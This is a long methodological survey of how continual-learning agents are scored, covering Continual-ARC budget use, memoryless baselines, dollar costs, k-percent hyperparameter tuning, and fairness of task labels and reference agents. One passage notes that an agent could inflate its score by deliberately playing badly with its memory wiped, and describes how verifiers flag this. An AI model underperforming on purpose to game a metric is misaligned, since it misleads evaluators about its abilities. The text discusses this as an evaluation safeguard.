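Each puzzle, or *instance*, gives the agent an input grid, and the agent has to produce the output grid. When it submits an answer, it learns only whether the answer is right. It can also buy a demonstration, which is another input for the same rule together with the correct output. A wrong answer costs 1 and so does a demonstration, with at most eight of each. The instance ends with a correct answer or the eighth wrong one, and an agent that fails pays the full 16, however little help it bought. If c_i is the charge for instance i, the budget used over n instances is

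U = (100/n) × [c_1/16 + c_2/16 + … + c_n/16].

Every failed instance counts as using 100% of its budget, so an agent can't lower its average by giving up on a puzzle without asking for help. For example, if an agent solves one instance with 4 units of a 16-unit budget and fails another, its average is 62.5%, the mean of 25% and 100%.

Suppose we scored the two imaginary agents this way after their last phase, with up to eight independent attempts per task and no demonstrations. The quick agent would fail tasks 1 and 2 and solve task 3 on its first attempt, using 67% of its budget. The retentive agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts, so it would average 0.25 mistakes per task and use only 1.6% of its budget. With one attempt per task, it would use 20%, the same as its failure rate. Allowing retries therefore reduces how much of the budget an occasional mistake uses, but a forgotten skill still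 uses the full budget for its task.

The full run has 200 instances, eight from each of 25 tasks. About four tasks are active at a time. Each task comes back after gaps of up to 141 instances, always with a new input, so a stored answer is useless. The amount of budget the agent uses during the run measures a kind of online performance. Afterwards, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it two tests of 100 instances each. The seen test has four new instances of each of the 25 tasks, and the unseen test has 100 tasks that never appeared in the run.

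### The same agent with its memory wiped

Budget use depends on both what the agent could already do and what it learned. Comparing early instances with later ones doesn't separate the two, because the later ones may be harder. For example, models with no memory used 3 to 16 percentage points more of their budget on return visits to a task than on first visits.

Lenton and colleagues therefore run each agent a second time on the same instances and wipe its memory before every one. The share learned during the run is

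L = (U_wiped − U) / (U_wiped − U_perfect),

where U_perfect is the spending of an imaginary agent that pays as much as the wiped agent on its first visit to each task and nothing after that. L is 0 for an agent that learns nothing, 1 for perfect memory, and negative if the agent's memory makes it worse.

Suppose the wiped agent uses 40% of its budget on every instance. Only 25 of the 200 instances are first visits, so an agent with perfect memory would use 40 × 25/200 = 5% on average. An agent that used 26% would save 14 of a possible 35 percentage points, giving an L of 0.40.

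On the two final tests, the score is the share of the wiped agent's spending that the learner saves:

S = (U_wiped − U) / U_wiped.

This ratio can make a small saving look large. Going from 2% of the budget to 1% gives an S of 0.50, while going from 100% to 90% gives only 0.10. An agent can also raise its S by playing badly when its memory is empty. When Lenton and colleagues verify others' results, they flag any agent that does worse with its memory wiped than the underlying model does alone.

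### Programs, notes and trained weights

Most of the agents used one of two language models, the small Qwen3.5-9B or the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. Some ran in a *harness*, software that lets a model run code and save files. The table shows what each agent kept between instances and what it saved, with 95% intervals that reflect variation between tasks:

| Model | What the agent keeps | L during the run | S on seen tasks | S on unseen tasks |
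|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Demonstrations it has bought | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen | One program per task | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.64) | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Qwen | Notes of its own choosing | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Qwen | Weights trained on GLM's moves | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.54) | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) |
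| GLM | Demonstrations it has bought | 0.41 (0.29 to 0.53) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| GLM | One program per task | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
| GLM | Notes of its own choosing | 0.12 (−0.16 to 0.36) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |

The agents with stored programs wrote a program for each task and kept it if it reproduced the demonstrations. When a task came back, the software ran the stored program before calling the model. This saved a lot on seen tasks and almost nothing on unseen ones, as we'd expect, because a program for one rule doesn't solve another.

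Notes did worse than keeping the demonstrations. GLM wrote a rule for all 25 tasks, but at the start of each instance the harness showed it at most six notes, chosen before the task was known. On 154 return visits the agent already had a note about the task, but it saw that note on only 40 of them. It used 10.6% of its budget on those 40 visits and 23.7% on the rest. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, check and reuse a program for each task, its saving on seen tasks rose to 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84).

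Training the weights was the only approach that clearly helped with unseen tasks. Qwen played the puzzles, GLM gave the move it would have made in each situation Qwen reached, and training adjusted Qwen's weights to imitate those moves. In a separate test of notes, Lenton and colleagues included all 71 of GLM's note files in every request to Qwen. Qwen saved 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72) on seen tasks but only 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) on unseen ones.

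Some of the gain from training came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved about 18 of the 100 unseen tasks inside the harness and 31 without it. A page of playing advice raised its score in the harness to between 22 and 33, while training raised it to between 47 and 52. The trained agent used about 60% of its budget on unseen tasks, compared with 85% for the wiped agent and 74% for Qwen without the harness. The trained agent's saving is about 0.29 relative to the wiped agent, but would be about 0.18 relative to Qwen without the harness.

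### Most of these agents don't learn from reward

Continual-ARC tests agents that learn from experience, but none of the agents in the table was trained on reward. Most have fixed weights and store text or programs, and the trained version of Qwen learned to imitate a teacher. The results are therefore weak evidence of how EWC, PackNet or other continual reinforcement learning methods would compare.

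Lenton and colleagues tried a *policy gradient*, which trains a model to repeat actions that led to success. Qwen could learn only from the puzzles it solved, and progress stalled after a few early wins. They also tried *self-distillation*, which trains the model to act without help as it would after seeing the teacher's move. Qwen often mistook the teacher's move for one it had already made, and it played worse than before training. They describe both methods as first attempts, so a better reinforcement learning method might still succeed. It could use the negative of the charge as its reward.

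### Listing the cost beside the score

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, also compare each agent with a memoryless version of itself, but they report its cost in dollars separately. Their agents work through six series of related problems, such as fixing bugs in one codebase or playing poker against one opponent. The normalised gain is

gain = (r − r_memoryless) / (r_max − r_memoryless),

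where r is the agent's average reward and r_max is the highest possible average. Continual World's forward transfer has the same form, with a reference agent in place of the memoryless one. The normalised reward instead compares every agent with GPT-5.4 running without memory, which scores 0. Five of the twelve systems show how the three measures can differ:

| Model | What it keeps | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost of a full run |
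|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole conversation | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole conversation | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Whole conversation | 8.0 | 16.4 | $7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, an updated list of lessons | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |

With a notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained almost as much from experience as GPT-5.4 with its whole conversation, but its reward was far lower. The lower reward would matter more to a buyer than to a researcher studying memory, who would care more about the gain. ACE cost the most and gained the least of the five, so it looks like a poor choice. The choice between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash with whole conversations depends on whether Sonnet's extra 9 points of gain are worth another $22.80 to the user, or about $2.50 a point.

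The rewards also differ between versions of the results. The leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* lists a reward of 18.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 given its whole conversation, while Asawa and colleagues report 10.2%. Both report the same gain and cost for it.

### From a limit to a price

An experimenter can repeat the test with several different fixed limits. In *EmbodiedCLBench*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated household chores. The agents first practised two simple tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, then attempted a longer one that combined similar actions. The limit was the number of steps in the shortest solution, usually 12 for the longer tasks, plus a few extra.

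In one experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the allowance from zero to six extra steps. Success rose with the allowance, but at every setting agents that kept a full record of their practice did best, followed by agents that kept a written summary, then agents that had not practised. With no extra steps, their success rates were 15%, 7% and 0%.

The order was stable across limits in this experiment, which used only Qwen3.8-Flash in one harness. It changed with GPT-5.6 Terra, where summaries beat full records by 34% to 16% in the same harness with three extra steps.

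There is a simple connection between these limits and a price. Let s_k be the success rate with k extra steps. Suppose each extra step costs 1, a failure costs 7, and the agent acts the same way whatever the limit. Its average charge is then

(1 − s_0) + (1 − s_1) + … + (1 − s_6).

For example, an agent that needs two extra steps fails at limits 0 and 1 and receives a penalty of 2. Penalizing extra steps is therefore equivalent to adding up the failure rates at all seven limits. A method that succeeds most often at every limit must also have the lowest penalty. If two methods' success curves crossed, which method did better at a single limit would depend on the limit chosen, while the penalty would account for all seven.

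### One average, two opposite failures

Combining several results into one number can also hide what went wrong. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, studied programs that improve an agent by rewriting its instructions or the code around its language model. Each program first had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line problems. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agent on all 22 before allowing another 200 runs of improvement on the full set. The "lifelong average" is the mean of three success rates:

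| Test | Original agent | GEPA | Meta Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 tasks | 62.5% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| All 22, before more improvement | 56.8% | 54.5% | 68.2% |
| All 22, after more improvement | 56.8% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Lifelong average | 58.7% | 66.0% | 64.6% |

GEPA and Meta Harness had similar averages but failed in opposite ways. GEPA expanded the agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103, much of it specific to the first 12 tasks. The agent then did slightly worse than the original when the new tasks arrived, and recovered after GEPA could work on those tasks too. Meta Harness made general repairs that carried over well, but its second round of changes made the agent worse.

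Every task was tested twice, so the full set has only 44 trials. Over the two tests on all 22 tasks, each method succeeded 56 times. The difference between 66.0% and 64.6% comes entirely from a single trial on the first 12 tasks. Someone might prefer GEPA if they can improve the agent again whenever new tasks appear, and Meta Harness otherwise. A third method, from the researchers' own company, averaged 76.4% and led at every stage.

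### What the price leaves out

Counting wrong answers and demonstrations against the budget measures how much an agent has to be told before it succeeds. This is useful when feedback is the scarce resource, for example when a busy colleague has to check each answer. It doesn't measure computation or clock time.

The score for the trained version of Qwen did not account for the computation or money spent on training, or for the information in the teacher's replies. Training for a run of 200 puzzles took 263 GPU-hours and cost about $1,182, plus $71 for some 21,000 replies from the teacher. The agent retrained after almost every puzzle, but 152 of the 177 rounds of training left its weights unchanged. An agent that learned equally well with a tenth of the computation would have had the same score.

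Lenton and colleagues record computation but don't convert it to a common unit, because they know of no fair way to equate a weight update with a long prompt, and "any fixed rate would decide the comparison in advance." *PANDO* (2026) points out a related problem with agents that use websites. Some do their resource-intensive preparation before the benchmark starts measuring, while others do it during the tasks, so the measurements can favour an agent just because it prepared earlier.

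*Measure Learning at Steady State* (Bajaj, 2026) shows that the choice of resource can change which agent looks more efficient. A language model answered 174 questions about a Formula 1 database, either in one long conversation or in a new conversation for each question. In the long conversation, it got 74 answers right, compared with 65 in the separate conversations, and averaged 1.07 database queries per question, compared with 4.78. But the long conversation cost $9.92, compared with $4.55, because the model had to process a growing history.

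Memory saved 646 queries for an extra $5.37, or about 0.8 cents per query saved. Ignoring the nine extra correct answers, it was worthwhile only if a query cost more than that. Over the last 40 questions, the cost per query saved rose to 1.3 cents. These amounts are rough because Bajaj ran the long conversation only once with this model, but a score based on queries alone would not have shown the rising cost.

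The relative penalties for mistakes and failures can also reverse a close ranking. In the second half of the Continual-ARC run, GLM solved 94 of 100 instances with notes of its own choosing, with an average penalty of 2.2 per solved instance. When the experimenters asked it after every instance to save anything useful, it solved 98, with an average penalty of 2.6. With a penalty of 16 for each failure, the overall averages are 3.0 and 2.8, so asking after every instance looks slightly better. If the penalty for failure were 8, the averages would be 2.5 and 2.7, and the order would reverse. The difference is too small to show which method is better.

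Recalculating an agent's score with different charges assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under them. Under an earlier version of the rules, a failed instance added 8 to the score, plus the charge for any demonstrations the agent had requested. After changing this to a flat 16, Lenton and colleagues repeated their GPT-6 Luna runs, because an agent that expects to fail can now request every remaining demonstration without adding to its score. They also ran GLM again with limits of 4 and 16 on wrong answers or demonstrations. Stored programs still saved more than stored demonstrations on the seen test, and unguided notes saved the least.

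Experimenters can also test several fees. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) compares programs that can consult an expert for a fee before making a prediction. It adds the fees to the squared prediction error and repeats the comparison at six different fees.

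## How much of the run may be used for tuning

The limits and charges described so far apply to the run that produces an agent's score. The designer has usually made many earlier runs to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the size of the replay buffer. If a designer tries 30 settings on Continual World's 20-million-step sequence and reports the best result, the search takes 600 million steps, or about 3,000 hours of running time.

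*Lifetime tuning* means choosing an agent's settings by trying them over the whole run on which it is then scored. It also lets the designer see in advance what the agent will face. In this example, the designer has watched agents go through the whole sequence 30 times before the scored run begins. Nobody can do this with a robot at work, because it would mean running the robot for its whole working life and then returning to the first day to try a lower learning rate.

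Researchers in continual learning have objected for years to tuning by going through a sequence once per hyperparameter setting. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that this breaks the assumption that the learner sees a single stream of data. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) makes the same objection and recommends that methods at least avoid influential hyperparameters. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024) argues that tuning and scoring on the same sequence overestimates an algorithm's ability. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) describes tuning this way as the most popular approach, but unusable in practice.

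### Tuning on the first k percent

Mesbahi (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a limit on how much of the agent's lifetime the designer may use. The procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenter sets the length of the scored run, n steps, and the percentage k of it that is open to tuning.
2. For each setting, the designer trains new agents for ⌊0.01 × k × n⌋ steps, where the brackets mean rounding down.
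3. The designer picks one setting by a stated criterion, such as the average reward over the last tenth of this window.
4. With that setting fixed, the designer trains new agents for all n steps, using several random seeds, and reports their performance.

The agents in step 4 start from scratch, so the scored run includes the stretch the designer has already seen. This stretch hardly affects the score when k is 1, but makes up a fifth of it when k is 20.

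The rule limits how far into the run the designer can tune, but not how many steps the search takes in total. DQN, which estimates the value of each action, has more than 14 hyperparameters. In one of Mesbahi's tests, the ranges for seven of them give 960 combinations. Trying each combination once for 1% of the run would take almost ten times as many steps as the full run.

### How the standard algorithms did

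Mesbahi tested DQN in three environments and SAC, the algorithm used in Continual World, in a fourth:

| Test | Algorithm | Scored run | Tuning window | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary Catch | DQN | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps (1%) | Two parts of the observation trade places every 10,000 steps |
| Continuing Cart-pole | DQN | 10 million steps | 100,000 steps (1%) | Nothing |
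| Jelly Bean World | DQN | 1.5 million steps | 300,000 steps (20%) | The rewards of some objects switch every 150,000 steps |
| Walking, then running | SAC | 1 million steps | 10,000 training steps (1%) | The task switches halfway |

In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects. A perfect agent catches all of them and a random one about 20%. In Cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. If the pole falls, the software stands it back up and the run continues. Jelly Bean World is an endless grid of coloured objects. Some always give a small reward, while the reward for others alternates between −1 and +2. The last test uses a simulated four-legged robot.

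Mesbahi compared agents tuned on a short window with agents tuned over the whole lifetime on Catch and Cart-pole, and with agents using default settings on the other two tests. Each result averages ten seeds. The agents tuned on a short window tended to learn faster at first but do worse later. On Catch and Cart-pole, their performance collapsed after the tuning window, whichever of three criteria Mesbahi used to choose the settings. SAC improved quickly at walking, but its performance dropped when the task switched, and it then learned almost nothing about running.

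DQN's collapse on Cart-pole is the most surprising because the task's rules never change, so the agent's own learning must have caused it. It is also the clearest evidence that good early performance doesn't predict good performance over the agent's lifetime, since the designer had already seen the only task the agent would face.

The SAC result is harder to interpret because the tuned and default agents differed in ways unrelated to the length of the tuning window. The search covered replay buffers of up to 10,000 steps, while the default agent had a buffer of a million. It also didn't include the default learning rate of 0.0003. In addition, SAC explored at random for 10,000 steps before the 10,000 training steps, so the designer actually saw 2% of the run.

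### Why a short window favours fast learners

On Catch, tuning on 1% of the run selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. A higher learning rate produces larger updates, which make the agent improve sooner. If the damage from these updates appears only after step 100,000, it can't affect the choice made by tuning on 1% of the run.

A simpler problem shows the same effect. Suppose a program estimates a fixed number from noisy readings and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each one. If the first estimate is off by 1 and the readings have a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error after t readings is

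(1 − α)^(2t) + [α/(2 − α)] × [1 − (1 − α)^(2t)].

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second comes from noise. After 10 readings, the error is 0.17 with α = 0.1 and 0.82 with α = 0.01, so a designer who stopped there would choose 0.1. After 1,000 readings, the errors are 0.053 and 0.005, so 0.01 is the better choice. In this example, the only lasting harm from the larger α is noise. In a neural network, large updates may also damage the ability to learn.

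Tuning on short windows similarly led to less exploration. On Cart-pole, the agent tuned on 1% of the run took a random action on 1% of steps, compared with 10% for the agent tuned on the whole run. Exploration lowers reward at first and raises it later, so it looks wasteful in a short test. Agents tuned on short windows also tended to begin learning sooner, with less experience in the replay buffer.

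Mesbahi then repeated the Catch and Cart-pole experiments with k set to 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100. DQN generally did better as k increased.

### Methods that preserve the ability to learn

Mesbahi also tested additions to DQN and SAC that help a network stay plastic. One penalises large weights, and another penalises the weights' distance from their random starting values. *CReLU* gives each unit two outputs, one active when its input is positive and the other when it is negative, so half the outputs are always active. *Layer normalisation* rescales the signals within each layer. *PT-DQN* adds the estimates of a permanent network, which learns slowly, and a transient network, which learns quickly and is reset from time to time.

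| Addition to DQN | Catch, 1% | Cart-pole, 1% | Jelly Bean World, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | Good | Smaller collapse, then steady decline | Better than plain DQN |
| Penalty on distance from starting weights | Good | Smaller collapse, then steady decline | Best |
| CReLU | Good | Good under one criterion, poor under two | Good until the third change, then collapsed |
| Layer normalisation | Poor under two criteria, fair under one | Good under all three | Worse than the other additions, at times worse than plain DQN |
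| PT-DQN | Good | Fairly steady under two criteria | Better than plain DQN |

Most of the additions helped, but none was reliably best. Layer normalisation did well on Cart-pole and badly in Jelly Bean World. The penalty on distance from the starting weights was the most effective in Jelly Bean World, but it made SAC worse on the robot task, where CReLU combined with weight normalisation worked best. The ranking also depended on k. In Jelly Bean World, CReLU did poorly with 1% tuning but improved with larger windows, while layer normalisation went from fairly good to bad.

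The search was more thorough for some methods than for others. Mesbahi tried three values for the strength of each of the two penalties. If the search combined these with all of DQN's ranges, it tested three times as many settings for each penalised agent as for plain DQN. The extra attempts could explain some of the penalised agents' advantage, but not the gains from CReLU and layer normalisation, which have no strength to tune.

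The conclusions became more favourable to recent continual learning algorithms as the work developed. The first version, *Tuning for the Unknown* (2024), reports that performance eventually dropped in all cases as the lifetime grew longer. Mesbahi's thesis says this happened in many cases. The published version is *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2025), by Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues. It reports that all the algorithms succeeded equally well with lifetime tuning, but that the recent continual learning algorithms outperformed the standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime.

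Mesbahi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the mixed progress in the field. If plain DQN with the right learning rate can match a specialised algorithm, an experiment with lifetime tuning will show no benefit from the specialised one. The benefit appears only when the right learning rate cannot be known in advance.

Lifetime tuning does not always hide the differences between algorithms. In Continual World, the methods' final scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.80 even though the designers chose the settings by final performance. That benchmark tests old tasks again at the end, and a better learning rate alone is unlikely to make a fine-tuned network remember ten different tasks. The k-percent experiments score the agent on its current performance, so it can succeed by adapting quickly and steadily, which depends heavily on its settings.

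### Tuning on different tasks

Another remedy is to tune on tasks that don't count toward the score. Chaudhry and colleagues did this with image classifiers. They set aside the first three of 20 tasks for tuning and made as many passes over them as they liked. They chose the setting with the best average accuracy on those three tasks, reset the network, and trained it on the other 17 in a single pass.

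In Continual World, this would also cut the time needed to try 30 settings from 3,000 hours to about 450, because three tasks take 3 million steps. But the longer sequence visits each of its ten tasks twice, so the three tuning tasks would return in the second half. The experimenter would have to remove both visits to each, leaving 14 of the 20 phases.

Chaudhry and colleagues assume that the tuning tasks and the scored tasks come from the same distribution, which they consider reasonable because users would often have similar tasks in practice. Even then, the number of tasks can matter. They introduced the procedure partly because methods such as EWC are sensitive to penalty strength. EWC's penalties add up over tasks, as the MEAL results showed, so a strength that is ideal for three tasks may be far too high for seventeen.

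Kumar et al. instead tuned on a separate sequence. In their experiment with scrambled images of digits, they chose the settings on one *development sequence*, then reset the network and the replay buffer and trained the agent on three evaluation sequences. The development and evaluation sequences shared no scrambling patterns. A development sequence can be as long as an evaluation sequence, so it can expose an agent that learns fast and later collapses. However, the designer still finds out how long tasks last and how much they differ, and can choose a learning rate to suit. Tuning on k percent keeps the designer from seeing later changes in these conditions, but also from seeing failures that take a long time to develop.

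To evaluate an agent over a single unbroken life, Meinert and colleagues propose publishing the world generator, its configuration and the length of the evaluation in advance, but withholding the random seeds that produce the test worlds. Designers can then tune their agents in as many other worlds as computing time allows. Fixing the length prevents experimenters from stopping at a moment that suits a favoured agent. It also lets designers plan for the end of the run, whereas Mesbahi wants them to work as if they didn't know when it would come.

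*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* tuned PPO only on the original version of each environment, and tuned the continual learning methods on both the original version and the first changed one. This fits the tuning to what each method is meant to do, but any advantage of the continual methods over PPO may partly come from having seen a change during tuning.

### The score used for tuning

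A designer also has to decide which score the tuning should maximise. Suppose the quick and retentive imaginary agents are two settings of the same algorithm, and the designer chooses between them by their average success rate, at the end of the tuning window, on the tasks started so far:

| Tuning window | Quick | Retentive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 steps (20%) | 1.00 | 0.48 | Quick |
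| 110,000 steps (37%) | 0.25 | 0.44 | Retentive |
| 120,000 steps (40%) | 0.50 | 0.48 | Quick |
| 150,000 steps (50%) | 0.50 | 0.60 | Retentive |
| 300,000 steps (100%) | 0.33 | 0.80 | Retentive |

The choice alternates because the quick setting scores poorly just after a task switch and recovers within 20,000 steps. If the designer used the area under the curve instead, the quick setting would be chosen with every window. Papers could then present both agents as the properly tuned version of the algorithm.

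Continual World tuned each method for final performance and then also compared the methods on forward transfer, which weakens any claim about how much a method can transfer. EWC, for example, transferred worse than fine-tuning. But EWC with a penalty strength of zero is fine-tuning, so choosing the penalty for transfer alone could have raised EWC's score from −0.17 to about 0.20, though it would then have forgotten nearly everything.

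This mismatch doesn't affect the comparison of final performance, although that comparison still depends on having seen the end of the run. PackNet's good transfer also stands, because the designers weren't aiming for it. Reporting both scores from the same settings is right, because taking each method's final performance from one setting and its transfer from another would describe an agent that doesn't exist. Plotting both scores for several penalty strengths would be more informative, since it would show how much transfer EWC loses for each gain in memory.

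Mesbahi found a similar difference between criteria for selecting hyperparameters. Choosing the setting with the best worst-seed performance tended to give smaller learning rates, more exploration and a later start to learning than choosing by average performance. On Cart-pole, CReLU worked well only with the more cautious worst-seed criterion.

### Objections to a short window

The value of k is arbitrary, and the results depend on it. Mesbahi advises choosing a window long enough for the agent to perform fairly well and encounter some but not all of the changes. That is why the window for Jelly Bean World is 20% of the run, which covers each version of the rewards once. The percentage also depends on the length of the run, which the experimenter chooses too. Tuning for 100,000 steps uses 1% of a 10-million-step run but 10% of a 1-million-step run.

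Reporting results for several values of k would help, and it need not require extra training during the search. One full-length run per setting contains all the shorter windows, so the experimenter can use the same logs to work out which setting each k would select. But running every setting at full length uses more computation, and saving computation is one of the reasons to choose a small k.

More tuning doesn't always lead to a better choice, partly because good settings can score almost the same. With CReLU on Cart-pole, the setting chosen with k = 10 averaged 0.9942 over its tuning window, and the one chosen with k = 5 averaged 0.9926 over the same steps, but the second did noticeably better over the whole lifetime. Mesbahi suggests using more seeds during tuning, or a selection method that accounts for variation between runs.

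A more serious problem is that a short window may contain no change. One percent of the longer Continual World sequence is 200,000 steps, a fifth of the first phase. EWC has no old tasks to protect yet, so every penalty strength produces the same agent and the designer would be choosing at random. The window would have to exceed 5% of the run before the settings could make any difference. Even then, selecting by reward on the current task would tend to favour a weak penalty, because remembering an old task helps only when somebody tests it or it returns.

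A full search can also be reasonable. *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) introduces an image classifier with no special hyperparameters of its own. To give competing methods their best chance, the paper tunes each one separately for every dataset and way of dividing it into tasks, although nobody could tune them so well in practice. If the new method still wins, its lead can't be due to badly tuned competitors. The argument is weaker when the new method has many hyperparameters of its own and goes through the same search.

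The choice of tuning method may also matter less on some benchmarks than on others. Lee and colleagues conclude that, on the popular image classification benchmarks they examined, practitioners can choose a realistic tuning method for reasons other than performance, such as how much computation it needs. They also conclude that researchers need different benchmarks to tell tuning methods apart. The collapse of DQN after tuning on 1% of the run suggests that long reinforcement learning runs can provide such a test.

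Some designers can tune over a lifetime before deployment because they have a good simulator. Mesbahi accepts this, and accepts that a designer whose environment is basically stationary can take advantage of it. The proposal is meant to encourage better agents for continual learning, not to prescribe how to tune real systems. A simulator of a water treatment plant, one of the examples in the thesis, could cover the usual seasons but might leave out a new pollutant or a failing pump. An experimenter can imitate this by allowing unlimited tuning in one version of a simulated plant, then scoring the agent in another version with faults the designer has not seen.

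## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

A comparison between two agents can be unfair even when they have the same computation, tuning budget and number of steps. One agent may receive information that the other has to work out. The result may also depend on the choice of reference agent, the order of the tasks, luck, or the learning algorithm that the continual learning method builds on.

### What the agent is told

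If the experimenter tells the quick imaginary agent when each phase ends and which task it faces in the final test, the agent can save a copy of its network at the end of each phase and load the right copy for the test. Its final performance rises from 0.33 to 1.00, ahead of the retentive agent's 0.80, although it learns exactly as before. If the experimenter announces the switches but doesn't name the task in the test, the agent has to guess which copy to load, and with random guessing its final performance falls back to 0.33.

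Liu and colleagues point out that using a separate agent for each task is a very strong baseline when a task label shows which agent to use. A benchmark that supplies labels should include this baseline and state how much memory it uses.

Meinert and colleagues distinguish labels from *boundary signals*, which announce that the task has changed. A label helps the agent choose how to act. A boundary signal lets the learning software decide when to save or protect what the agent has learned. In 3RL, one of the methods they review, the agent acts without a label, but its software keeps separate buffers for the current task and old tasks, so it still needs to know about the switch. The strict kind of test they favour has three conditions:

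- *task-free*: the agent gets no labels or boundary signals, though it may divide up its experience in its own way;
- *non-episodic*: the agent lives one uninterrupted life, with no resets that undo the consequences of its actions;
- *online*: new experience can keep changing the agent's later behaviour.

A test can meet one condition without the others. An instruction such as "close the window" is compatible with a task-free test if it only conveys the desired outcome. Online learning doesn't require the weights to change either, because a lasting memory can also alter behaviour. The table follows Meinert and colleagues' review:

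| Test | Task-free | Non-episodic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | No | No | Yes |
| CORA | For some agents | No | Yes |
| Robot tasks of Sharma and colleagues | Yes, with goals supplied | Partly, since resets are rare | Yes |
| Jelly Bean World with PT-DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AgarCL, main game | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three tests are closest to the setting Meinert and colleagues want, but none of them cleanly measures whether an agent has kept an old skill. Continual World measures this well because its tasks are labeled and any of them can be run again.

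CORA reports results together for agents that receive different information. EWC receives task-boundary signals, while the replay method CLEAR works without them. On the Atari games, EWC has a forgetting score of 0.7 and CLEAR 1.1, and the signals may account for some of that difference.

Continual Bench gives boundary signals only to the methods that need them. But its planning agents can use the current reward function to compute the reward of actions they have never tried, while SAC learns only from the rewards it receives. Part of the planners' advantage over SAC comes from this extra information.

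A fair comparison has to hold the number of tasks equal. In the twenty-task Continual World sequence, PackNet gives each task 5% of the roughly 200,000 weights it manages, or about 10,000. A twenty-first task would have no free weights. If the designer had allowed for 100 tasks as a precaution, each would get only about 2,000, although later tasks could still use the frozen weights of earlier ones.

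**Separate output layers.** Wołczyk and colleagues replaced the separate output layers with one shared layer on the ten-task sequence and added the task label as an input, so the agents still knew which task they faced. EWC's forgetting rose from 0.03 to 0.14, and its forward transfer fell from 0.02 to −0.25. PackNet still forgot nothing, but its transfer fell from 0.38 to 0.24. EWC also needed a penalty ten times weaker with the shared layer, so keeping the old setting would have put it at a disadvantage.

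When an agent gets no task label, a low test score can mean that it has lost the skill or that it has failed to select the right one. Meinert and colleagues describe a method that keeps incompatible policies in separate output layers and uses the rewards it receives during the test to pick one. An experimenter can also repeat the final test with task labels, and if the score recovers, the agent still had the skill.

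The simplest way to deal with unequal information is to compare only agents that receive the same information. If a method can work with or without the extra information, running it both ways also shows how much that information affects its performance.

### The reference agent

Powers and colleagues avoid the from-scratch reference runs needed to measure forward transfer, because these would effectively double the computation in CORA. That is right if each reference run gets as many steps on its task as the whole sequence spends on that task, and if every method needs its own reference runs. Otherwise, they can add much less computation. CORA's Atari sequence takes 1.5 billion frames over five passes, and reference runs for the first pass alone would add 300 million, or 20%. In Continual World, one set of reference runs takes 10 million steps per seed. If eight methods share it, it adds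 about 6% to their combined 160 million steps.

Sharing a reference creates another problem, which is visible on the first task. Forward transfer should be zero there, because the agent has no earlier experience to transfer. In Continual World, it is 0.13 for fine-tuning, EWC and MAS, 0.43 for Perfect Memory and −0.49 for PackNet. Fine-tuning, EWC and MAS should all behave like the reference agent on the first task, so their shared 0.13 may be due to chance in the reference runs.

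The larger differences probably come from settings. Perfect Memory uses four times as many examples per update as the baseline, and PackNet caps its gradients. Leaving out the first task would raise PackNet's mean transfer only from 0.18 to 0.21. But if its settings slow its learning on later tasks too, the score understates how much it transfers. A reference run with each method's own settings would correct for this, but it takes more computation.

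**Unequal penalties for the same failure.** Perfect Memory's forward transfer was −2.92 both times it trained on pushing an object and −0.24 both times it trained on placing one on a shelf. The repeated values suggest that it never succeeded at either task. With an area under the curve of 0, the formula becomes

FT = −AUC_ref / (1 − AUC_ref),

which depends only on the reference agent. The two scores imply reference areas of about 0.74 and 0.19. The same complete failure therefore counts twelve times as much on the task that the reference agent finds easier.

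Dividing an agent's score by the reference agent's score gives too much weight to tasks on which the reference agent is weak. Suppose an agent reaches 80% of the reference score on nine tasks. On a tenth, it scores 0.10 and the reference agent only 0.02, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 1.22, so the agent appears to be 22% better than the reference although it did worse on nine of the ten tasks. Publishing the raw scores would let readers see this.

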